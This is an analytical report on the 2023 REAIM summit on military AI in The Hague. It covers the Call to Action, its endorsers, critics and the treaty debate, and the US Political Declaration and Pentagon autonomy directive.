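# The 2023 Hague summit on military AI (REAIM) and its Call to Action

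## Why the summit was held, who came and who endorsed its text

The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was the first international summit on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence held it at the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people came from governments, arms and software companies, universities and campaign groups. At the close, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, presented the Call to Action, a non-binding text of 25 paragraphs that 57 states and territories have endorsed. On the same day, the United States launched its own declaration, the Dutch announced an expert commission, and South Korea offered to host a second summit.

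### Military AI and the rules that already applied

Much military use of AI involves no weapons. Three weeks before the summit, Hoekstra and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, wrote to the lower house of the Dutch parliament that AI would be largely decisive for data analysis, decision support and surveillance. Their letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), takes its title ("International Security Strategy") from the parliamentary file, as do the other letters about the summit. A decision-support system analyses data or recommends actions or possible targets, and a human decides, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

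Military AI was already in use in the war in Ukraine in 2023. Software from the US company Palantir uses satellite and social media feeds to show an enemy army's position. On the summit's opening day, Sterling and van den Berg reported for Reuters that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp was describing his own company's product, but nobody at the summit treated military AI as hypothetical. Its uses have widened since. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), US forces used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though the details remain unconfirmed.

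International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the military use of AI. It obliges those who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, to call the attack off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people and require judgement. If a commander has seconds to approve a target that software has picked out of more data than any human could read, it is hard to tell whether the commander has exercised any judgement.

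Before the summit, governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, but not other military uses of AI, in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States set up an expert group in 2016, and in 2019 it produced 11 non-binding guiding principles. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. By early 2023, states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon system is, and the group had moved little closer to a ban, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

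Talks on autonomous weapons do not cover a program that proposes targets to a human, because the human still decides. The Asser Institute's *Panel Discussion on DSS and HMI at REAIM Summit* (2023), which announced the institute's own session at the summit, complained that policy debate had focused on autonomous weapons while armed forces were increasingly deploying decision-support systems. Civilian regulation did not close this gap. The European Union's AI Act, a draft in February 2023 and law since August 2024, excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, policymakers began paying more attention to military AI as a subject of its own in 2023.

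The term "responsible AI" predates the summit. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for all military uses of AI in February 2020. NATO followed in 2021, when all 30 members agreed to principles of lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (people must be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off) and bias reduction. Supporters of this approach assume that armed forces will use AI and focus on how they should design, test and supervise it. Campaigners for a treaty start by asking which systems no army should have at all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who spoke at the summit, doubted that the responsible-AI approach could prevent the uses people most object to.

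The hosts also chose a non-binding form. States endorse such a text by publicly stating their support, without parliamentary ratification, inspections or enforcement by a court. The text can still give other governments and campaigners a public position to cite, give a defence ministry a reason to write a policy, and keep a subject on the diplomatic calendar. Diplomats had a recent example in the political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, which 83 states endorsed in Dublin in November 2022. INEW's *Political Response*, a campaign network's account, describes that declaration as the first formal international recognition that such weapons are the leading cause of civilian casualties in armed conflict. But the Hague text covered the whole of military AI after about a year and a half of consultation, while the Dublin text had one narrow subject and followed a decade of campaigning.

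### What the Netherlands and South Korea wanted

The Dutch parliament had originally asked for a much stronger measure than a conference. In April 2019 Koopmans (2019), in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, put forward a motion about new weapons that are cheap and easy to make, could kill on an unprecedented scale, and fall outside the existing non-proliferation treaties. It called on the government to push, with like-minded countries, for the widest and most far-reaching treaty possible, or for other binding rules. In 2021 the government told parliament it would carry out the motion by holding a conference on AI, and some press reports trace the summit to that year rather than to the motion.

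By 2021 the aim had softened. In the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021), then foreign minister Knapen wrote of "a concrete step" towards international agreements on norms for military AI, based on existing law, but also of keeping the country's technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies. Hoekstra and Ollongren took up the plan in July 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. In the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), they began with the invasion and the need to invest in the armed forces, then turned to the risks of AI: unpredictable systems, a lack of human control, and escalation. The conference was to balance those risks against the "necessity and advantages" of AI for defence. From the start, then, the Netherlands wanted both rules for military AI and the technology itself, and these aims were somewhat in tension.

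The Dutch government considered weapons with autonomous features indispensable to a modern army. It wanted an international ban on those that cannot be used in line with international law, and regulation of the rest, with human judgement preserved whenever such weapons are used. Four days after the summit, Hammelburg, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, asked why the government had not sought a ban there. In Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), the parliamentary record of the exchange, the ministers replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject and improve understanding of it, which might help bring stronger regulation in time. They saw little support for negotiating on autonomous weapons outside the CCW talks, which include all the great military powers, and doubted that a treaty without those powers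 would work.

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' internal briefing *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023) states that binding agreements only make sense if enough countries support them. This reasoning is coherent, and it explains why the hosts wanted both the United States and China to endorse the text, even if that meant a text with little substance. It also meant that the government reported the 2019 motion as carried out based on a non-binding document.

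Dutch ministers told parliament in 2022 that the summit would take no decisions on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss the subject in Geneva. They repeated afterwards that REAIM was not an alternative forum for those discussions. Autonomous weapons still came up in the sessions.

South Korea joined when most of the plan was in place. By July 2022, the Dutch had settled the summit's three themes and begun talks with 17 countries about possible political results. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Mark Rutte agreed on a strategic partnership that November. *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* (Kang, 2023) describes the summit as part of carrying out that partnership. The Dutch ambassador in Seoul presented the summit as proof that small and medium-sized countries can start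 an international discussion.

In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (2023), the South Korean foreign minister gave three reasons for his country's involvement. South Korea sees itself as a leading Asian nation in AI, its government wanted a "digital order" built on freedom and human rights, and it faces North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. Park also warned that because AI is mostly invisible software and closely tied to ordinary economic life, countries that come late to it will resist any control that stops them developing their own, a difficulty the Dutch letters hardly mention. When he offered to host the second summit, he noted that South Korea had already hosted the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012 and a conference on cyberspace in 2013. The offer let the Dutch government keep its promise to parliament that the conference would not be a one-off.

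### Two days at the World Forum

Hoekstra opened the summit with three sentences written by ChatGPT, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). OpenAI had released the chatbot less than three months earlier, and much of the press coverage mentioned it. A film made for the summit then ran throughout the plenary sessions. It told a fictional story about AI in data analysis and surveillance systems, and expert panels discussed the dilemmas as they arose.

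The Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the ministers' report to parliament that June, records more than 45 smaller sessions alongside the plenaries, most of them run by outside organisations. It lists subjects from drone swarms and cyber defence to gender bias and AI in nuclear command and control. The Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022) lists Airbus, Thales, IBM and BAE Systems among the session hosts, along with the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

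Dutch institutes did much of the work. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, brought together a scientific and policy adviser from the Red Cross and researchers from Thales and TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, to discuss how a system meant to support a decision can end up replacing it. HCSS took part in a session on algorithmic warfare. Delft University of Technology ran an academic forum, whose participants argued that regulators should look at a system's design and testing as well as its use. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published a selection of the forum's papers in March.

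Companies exhibited their work in the Responsible Innovation Hub. Several exhibits listed in *REAIM 2023*, from NL AIC, a Dutch coalition of AI companies and institutes, illustrate the more ordinary uses of military AI. Saab showed collision detection at sea, the aerospace laboratory NLR showed software that interprets drone images, and Accenture showed the analysis of mission data. TNO's entry was titled "Predictive Warfare". Visitors could also watch robot dogs, and Amnesty International collected signatures for a ban on killer robots.

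Karp told the audience that the war in Ukraine had moved AI out of a "highly erudite ethics discussion" and that China and Russia had understood this. He also wanted the law to require companies to show which data had informed a decision, such as a strike on soldiers near a school. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's secretary general, shared a panel with the Dutch chief of defence and a Lockheed Martin executive. In *AI and the military*, Capelouto (2023) reports her answer to the idea that engineers can remove bias from military AI: "Wars are full of biases." She told Bloomberg that because of Ukraine everyone in the building thought of themselves as "the good guy", but that countries can change. Her worry was reasonable, because the session organisers and best-known speakers came largely from the West, as Just Security observed.

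Representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, held diplomatic talks behind closed doors on the second day. (Reports from the opening day put the number of countries at 50.) The hosts did not invite Russia after it invaded Ukraine. This left a major military power, then at war, outside a process meant to include as many countries as possible.

### Who endorsed the Call to Action

Sources differ on the number of endorsers. Bloomberg and a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder gave more than 60 countries. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), Kang and Courthouse News gave 60. The Dutch ministers told parliament "almost 60" in April and "more than 50" in June. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), dated the last day of the summit, has 57 entries, and Just Security gave the same figure a month after the event. One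 of the 57 is Palestine, which may be why the list's page refers to "countries and territories".

This report therefore counts 57 endorsers. The higher figures seem to come from a round number that circulated at the summit before anyone had checked the names, though no source confirms this. Most newspapers also wrote that countries "signed" the text, which makes it sound like a treaty. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* describes a more modest commitment, in which the listed countries underline the need to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help.

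The endorsers were disproportionately states that already had a policy of this kind. Twenty-seven of NATO's 30 members at the time endorsed the text, all but Albania, Hungary and Iceland, and they make up nearly half the total. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore also endorsed it. The only endorsers from Latin America were Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador, and the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa were Rwanda and Zimbabwe. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Russia did not endorse the text, although some web pages list it among the endorsers.

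China's was the endorsement the hosts valued most, and the ministers named China together with the United States whenever they reported the result. Although China endorsed the text, Tan Jian, the ambassador who led its delegation, asked that the United Nations serve as "the main channel" for governing AI, with more say for developing countries, according to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. He also said that China opposed "seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". The South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese diplomat had used much the same words at an earlier UN weapons review. China therefore came to The Hague with a settled position, and it could endorse the text without giving up any of that position because the text committed it to little.

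Israel sent a delegation but did not endorse the Call to Action. The Israeli news site Ynet attributed this to fear that such a commitment would leave the country at a disadvantage against its enemies, but it quoted no official, so this is a journalist's interpretation and not a stated policy. The explanation is plausible, because a government that expects to use AI in war may not want to be held even to a political promise that creates no legal duty.

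The war in Ukraine overshadowed the summit, but Ukraine neither attended nor endorsed the Call to Action, and the Reuters report gives no reason. Ukraine later endorsed the outcome of the 2026 summit in the same series, according to the *A Coruña Declaration* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the Call to Action. Austria did not endorse it either. Courthouse News wrote that the reasons for not endorsing were not immediately clear, and India's remain unclear. Brazil, South Africa and Austria had all been pressing for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security left open whether such states saw responsible AI as helping or threatening that effort. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty. Support for a treaty did not rule out endorsing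 the Call to Action. Chile had drafted elements of a binding framework with Brazil and Mexico in 2021 and still endorsed the Call.

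## What the Call to Action asks, and how observers judged it

The Call to Action is four pages long. An unnumbered preamble lists worldwide concerns about military AI, including unreliable systems, unclear liability and unintended escalation. Paragraphs 1 to 16 set out views the endorsers share, and paragraphs 17 to 25 contain requests to states, companies and researchers. The division is loose, since paragraph 6, one of the shared views, comes closest to a promise about how armed forces will behave.

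### The promises and their verbs

Nobody can enforce the Call to Action, so its verbs are the best guide to how much each state agreed to do. It never uses "shall" or "must", and seven of its first 16 paragraphs open with "We recognise". The table ranks the REAIM text's wording from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | Paragraphs | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "we will work to ensure" | 6 | Humans stay responsible and accountable |
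| "we are committed to" | 17 | Continuing the global dialogue |
| "should" | 10, 13 | Handling of data; users' understanding of AI |
| "call on" | 17, 23 | Everyone's contribution to security; companies' support for responsible use |
| "invite" | 16, 18, 19, 22, 25 | Joining discussions; training; national strategies; research; joining the Call |
| "encourage" | 11, 18, 23, 24 | Cooperation and sharing of good practice |
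| "welcome" | 20 | Initiatives by others |

In the Call to Action, governments use slightly firmer language for companies than for themselves. They "call on" the private sector to support responsible use, but only "invite" states to write national strategies.

In paragraph 6, the endorsers note that AI can shape decisions and promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This is the most substantial sentence in the Call, which makes it harder for a government to blame the software after a bad strike. But the endorsers promise only to try, and the promise covers who answers for a decision after it is made, so a government can still hold an officer responsible for a decision that the officer barely understood.

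Paragraph 12 addresses the decision itself more directly, stressing safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This is honest about the limits of oversight, but readers can interpret it in opposite ways. A cautious army would slow the system down until people can keep up, while a less cautious one would conclude that it can't expect much oversight from people who are short of time.

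Under paragraph 13, military users should "sufficiently understand" AI systems and the consequences of their limitations, such as biased data. This requires research, education and training on how people interact with and rely on the systems. It remains unclear how much understanding is sufficient.

Paragraph 10, on data, is more concrete. Under it, armed forces should collect, use, share, archive and delete data in line with international law and the relevant data standards. They should also have "adequate" data protection and quality controls from the early design phase, including for training data. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, says in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that training data can quickly lose its value once fighting starts,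 because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Paragraph 10 does not ask armed forces to retest or withdraw a system when that happens.

In paragraph 8, governments recognise that adopting AI too late "may result in a military disadvantage", while adopting it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, "may result in inadvertent harm". A defence ministry could quote this to support either buying quickly or testing for longer. The endorsers conclude only that they need to exchange more lessons about reducing risk.

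Paragraph 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. It is the easiest paragraph to check, because outsiders can see whether a government has published them. But it sets no deadline, required content or reporting process. NATO members already had common principles, so the invitation added little for them.

### What is missing, and the stricter standard

The Call does not contain the words "weapon", "autonomous", "autonomy" or "nuclear", or the phrases "international humanitarian law" or "human control". The endorsers referred to international law and, in paragraph 2, implied humanitarian law by using its terms "civilians and civilian objects", but they named none of its rules. They also left "responsible" undefined and included no prohibitions.

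Summit participants did discuss these subjects. SIPRI and the Swiss foreign ministry ran a session on AI in the nuclear domain (SIPRI 2023), and Just Security reported that human-machine teaming and meaningful human control were the most discussed topic in the open sessions. The text omits autonomous weapons because the Dutch wanted to leave decisions on them to the CCW talks in Geneva, but that does not explain why governments failed to name humanitarian law, which already binds them.

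Meaningful human control is the standard that many campaigners wanted. The British group Article 36 coined the phrase, and in a paper for the Geneva talks Article 36 (2016) started from two premises. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control either. The group then proposed four elements of control:

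- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability.

Paragraph 6 of the Call covers accountability. Paragraph 13 touches on information and paragraph 12 on timely judgement, though mostly on how difficult it is. The preamble raises reliability as a concern, and paragraph 8 mentions testing. The Call sets no requirement for what a person must know and be able to do before an attack. Ed Kronenburg, the Dutch envoy for the summit, told Bloomberg that the debate was "about who's taking ultimate responsibility for using the systems". Amnesty's Agnès Callamard told Bloomberg that people might set different thresholds for meaningful human control, but that there was a common feeling it was "the right entry point".

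Critics of the stricter standard fairly object that nobody has defined it precisely. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that it works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a battlefield test. Some munitions choose a target after launch and cannot return, and remote control can fail, as it often did with Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria. The US government objects that no single level of human judgement suits every context and that computers might perform some functions better than people.

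Article 36 argued in 2016 that "appropriate" or "effective" control would also be vague until states defined it. The same is true of "responsible" AI. But supporters of human control have at least offered details to debate. In their 2024 submissions to the UN Secretary-General, states listed the ability to switch a weapon off and limits on targets, duration, area and scale.

### An officer with seconds to decide

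Suppose a decision-support system combines drone video, phone signals and social media posts to propose 200 targets a day, and an officer has a few seconds to approve or reject each one. Paragraphs 6, 10, 12 and 13 of the Call to Action apply, as does the preamble's call for use "in full accordance with international legal obligations".

A government could claim to comply without changing much. It could record the officer's name beside each approval (paragraph 6), set up a data-quality office (10), describe the approval step as human oversight (12), send the officer on a course about biased data (13) and publish a national strategy (19). The officer would still have only a few seconds to review each approval. The state might well be violating its duty under humanitarian law to take feasible precautions, in which case it would also be violating the Call. But the Call would not help anyone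 show this, because it sets no minimum time for review and no test of whether the officer could realistically have refused.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a similar case from an investigation by +972 Magazine. The Israeli military reportedly used a system called Lavender in Gaza to nominate tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each nomination and in many cases checked only that the target was male, although they knew that the system made mistakes.

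Israel did not endorse the Call, but Britain and the United States did, and both have pursued faster targeting. In Estonia in 2025, British forces tested a prototype that they said could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven system, together with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets. Faster targeting is not unlawful in itself, and neither example shows that a state broke the Call, but both show that endorsers face the problem in paragraph 12 in practice.

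The ICRC thinks decision-support systems can help armed forces spare civilians, and it does not ask them to give the systems up. It objects to an officer attacking on a system's output alone and so becoming a "human rubber stamp". It also warns that people tend to rely on a machine even when other information casts doubt on its output, and that this automation bias grows worse under pressure. It recommends interfaces that let users challenge an output, tests with realistic civilian behaviour, legal reviews, and using each system only for tasks on which armed forces have rigorously tested it.

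Human Rights Watch goes further and wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and safeguards are in place. It also argues that an army that chooses a fast system cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping precautions. This seems right, since the army could have chosen to go slower. In the example, the officer would need evidence from outside the system, time to weigh it and real freedom to say no. If these conditions allowed 30 proper reviews a day, the army could approve at most 30 of the 200 targets.

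### Objections and replies

Critics immediately objected that the Call was not binding. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, quoted Jessica Dorsey, an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University, who said states could develop military AI however they saw fit "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" she asked. The hosts' view that rules need the support of the major powers partly answers her, because the United States and China would probably not have endorsed an enforceable text. But governments could have defined "responsible" without making anything binding. The experts in Sterling's report also complained that the statement left out AI-guided drones and the risk of escalation. It does leave out the drones, but the preamble mentions escalation, although the Call makes no request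 about it.

In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that campaigns for a treaty, mostly criticised the US declaration launched the same day as the Call to Action. But it also criticised the "vague and incoherent visions" in both texts, and complained that governments had released them at the closing ceremony, leaving participants no chance to engage with either.

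Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch made a more serious charge in *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, published by Just Security. They argued that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to appear to be "doing something", and that the Dutch and US texts could even encourage investment in autonomous weapons. They offered no evidence of that effect, and armies were already investing heavily. However, a defence ministry could cite paragraph 8's warning about adopting AI too late to support a budget request.

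The ICRC also wants binding rules, but it was more positive about the summit. In *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (March 2023), it listed REAIM among several signs of growing international attention, but particularly welcomed the Latin American and Caribbean call for a treaty. In *Autonomous weapons* (May 2023), it cited the summit as evidence of an "appetite for political action". It did not comment on the Call's wording in either statement.

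The ICRC's own position is more specific than anything in that text. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wants all other autonomous weapons to be limited in targets, duration, area and scale, used only where no civilians are present, and effectively supervised by humans. For decision-support systems, it starts from existing law and adds the measures described above, with new legal instruments where necessary.

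The most practical criticism came from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, which had endorsed the Call. In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, Teeratanabodee (2023) criticized the Call for lacking concrete plans, treating very different uses of AI alike, and praising the involvement of companies and civil society although they had taken no part in drafting it. She proposed that each supporting state draw up a roadmap and that the second summit check progress. She also wanted governments to sort uses by their autonomy and likely effect on civilians, and to include companies and NGOs in the drafting.

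Her criticism that the Call ignores the variety of military AI is slightly too harsh, because paragraph 7 recognises the need to assess different applications in different contexts. But the Call doesn't go on to make that assessment, so it treats logistics software and a targeting system alike. The Dutch could answer her criticism of the drafting by saying that they had consulted states region by region, talked to industry and held an expert workshop before the summit, though that is still less than letting outsiders comment on a draft. The roadmaps seem the best of her ideas, since they would have required no treaty and would have given paragraph 19 some substance.

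Defenders of the summit mostly conceded that the text lacked detail. Just Security called it "relatively unspecific" but valued that the discussion went beyond autonomous weapons, that both the United States and China endorsed the Call, and that officers, engineers, companies and campaigners heard one another. Hoekstra, quoted by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), also presented the Call as a beginning, saying, "We now need to take further steps."

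The wider scope is the strongest of these points, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the officer in the example. It also has a drawback. Human Rights Watch argued in 2026 that abstract language about "responsibility" risks obscuring duties that states already have under international law. It is harder to judge how much the American and Chinese endorsements matter, since neither government had to give anything up.

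### The treaty route

Supporters of a treaty soon had their own texts. The Belén Communiqué was issued at the Costa Rican conference on 23 and 24 February 2023, which the Netherlands, the United States and Russia attended as observers. Its signatories declared that "it is paramount to maintain meaningful human control" and called for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with both prohibitions and regulations. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) puts the number of signatories at 33, while the ICRC counted 32. Article 36 admitted that the communiqué contained no roadmap, but thought it made political work outside the CCW talks normal and brought in Caribbean states that had no seat there. The communiqué is much clearer than the Call about what its supporters want, but it is no more binding, and the states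 with the most advanced military AI did not join it.

Meetings in Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone followed. On 29 and 30 April 2024, Austria, which had not endorsed the Call, held a conference in Vienna with more than 1,000 participants, including officials from 144 states. Klare (2024) reports in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, found a "strong convergence" on banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and on regulating the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) quotes the chair's summary, in which Austria affirmed its commitment to work "for an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". Because the summary was Austria's own document, it does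 not show that all 144 states wanted a treaty.

Klare names 12 of the states that supported negotiations, among them Austria, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. Belgium, Chile and Germany, which had all endorsed the Call, also supported them. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, Britain and the United States preferred to stay with the CCW talks, and all seven had endorsed the Call. There is little sign that endorsing it moved the reluctant governments towards binding rules, which the Dutch ministers had hoped it would do.

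Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat, wrote in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that soft law would not be enough to stop states "from pushing the boundaries further". He may be right, but progress toward a treaty has been slow. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to agree on binding rules by 2026, and in August 2026 they were still asking. Al-Monitor (2026) reported their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They also noted that even arms manufacturers wanted more clarity about the law, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

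## The US Political Declaration

On the last day of the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration lists 12 non-binding practices for armed forces. Jenkins invited "all states to join us in implementing international norms" on military AI, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). No other government publicly endorsed the declaration for more than eight months.

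### Why Washington wanted its own text

American officials wanted more detail than the Call to Action offered. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US aim of defining "in far more granular detail" what irresponsible state behaviour looks like. State Department spokesman Vedant Patel described the text as the start of a consensus-building process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

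Washington also wanted an alternative to a treaty. In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (Arms Control Association, 2023), the policy analyst Shannon Bugos traced the initiative to the CCW talks in Geneva, where many states wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons and the United States resisted one. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) explains that voluntary practices leave armed forces more freedom and imply that existing law is adequate. Jenkins called the US approach "responsible speed", meaning that the military should pursue the benefits of AI while attending to safety and the law of war. A Stop Killer Robots official called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". This criticism is hard to justify from the 12 practices themselves but makes more sense as a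 complaint that Washington was drawing support away from a treaty.

### The Pentagon's own rules

Much of the declaration came from existing US policy. On 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

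Most of the directive concerns procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. At the first review, they check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or ask its operator for more input. At the second review, the officials look for evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy's countermeasures. They also check that operators are properly trained and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

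The directive has significant exemptions. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected need no senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are also exempt, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need, and the directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

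The revision expanded the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought it made a vague review process usable without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Both judgements can be true because the directive requires officials to examine a weapon carefully but rules out very little in advance.

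The directive also reprints the Pentagon's five AI principles from 2020, and several passages of the declaration repeat them almost word for word, including the call for "explicit, well-defined uses". But the declaration covers all military AI, from payroll systems to standalone software that proposes targets to an officer. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may well not cover such targeting software.

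### How 12 practices became 10

By November 2023, after negotiations with other governments, the 12 practices had become 10 measures. The drafters removed the practice on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions to a list of closing commitments. The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* therefore still contains the pledge to keep talking, although *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) says it had disappeared. The table shows the main differences, using the February text as printed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

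| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all critical actions | Nothing |
| Care in using AI | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" only |
| Protection of civilians | Legal reviews and similar steps | The same, plus considering how AI could protect civilians better |
| Audits | Auditable methods, data and documents | Also transparent, but only to a state's own defence staff |
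| Training | Users understand a system's capabilities and limits | Users also learn to resist automation bias |
| Unintended behaviour | Systems must be able to detect problems and switch off | "Appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Nothing |

Depp considered every change except the nuclear one to be an improvement or very minor, which seems too generous. The ability to switch a system off, a design requirement in February, became an example of a safeguard in November. The drafters also removed the phrase about human judgment, the central standard of Directive 3000.09. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) go through the revised text measure by measure but do not explain that deletion, although Shawn Steene, a Pentagon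 adviser, had worked on the declaration.

The February nuclear clause asked states to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. It therefore covered the information that reaches a leader as well as the final order. The United States, Britain and France had used the same words in a joint paper in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

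The November text omits the clause and does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp says this is because many signatories did not want to appear to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. He names no government or official, but the explanation is plausible because Austria, Ireland, Malta and San Marino, which endorsed the revised declaration, all belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

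The deletion did not change US nuclear policy. The Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026. But Washington lost a chance to get other nuclear powers to make the same promise in this text. Depp suggested pursuing the promise among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council instead, and the wording returned in the outcome text of the 2024 Seoul summit.

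### What the measures ask of an army

Under the November measures, a state with the software that proposes 200 targets a day to an officer should take steps, such as a legal review, to make sure that its forces will use it lawfully. Senior officials should oversee its development and deployment because mistakes could kill people. Developers should define its purpose, for example finding artillery in open country, and test it thoroughly for that purpose throughout its life. An army that later wanted to use it to identify people in a city would need to define and test that use too. If the software keeps learning from new data, the army should monitor whether its critical safety features still work.

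The officer's training should cover automation bias and what the software can and cannot do. The ministry's own staff should be able to audit the data, methods and documents behind the system. Steene and Jenks stress that this measure gives outsiders no right to inspect anything, so it would help a military investigator after a strike goes wrong, but not a journalist or a victim's family.

States should also take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks explain that some bias may be deliberate, as when an army designs promotion software to favour people with language skills, and that nobody can eliminate unintended bias completely. An army should also have safeguards that detect and stop unintended behaviour, with stricter ones where a failure would do more harm. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket's automatic monitoring and self-destruct system, which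 can react faster than a person.

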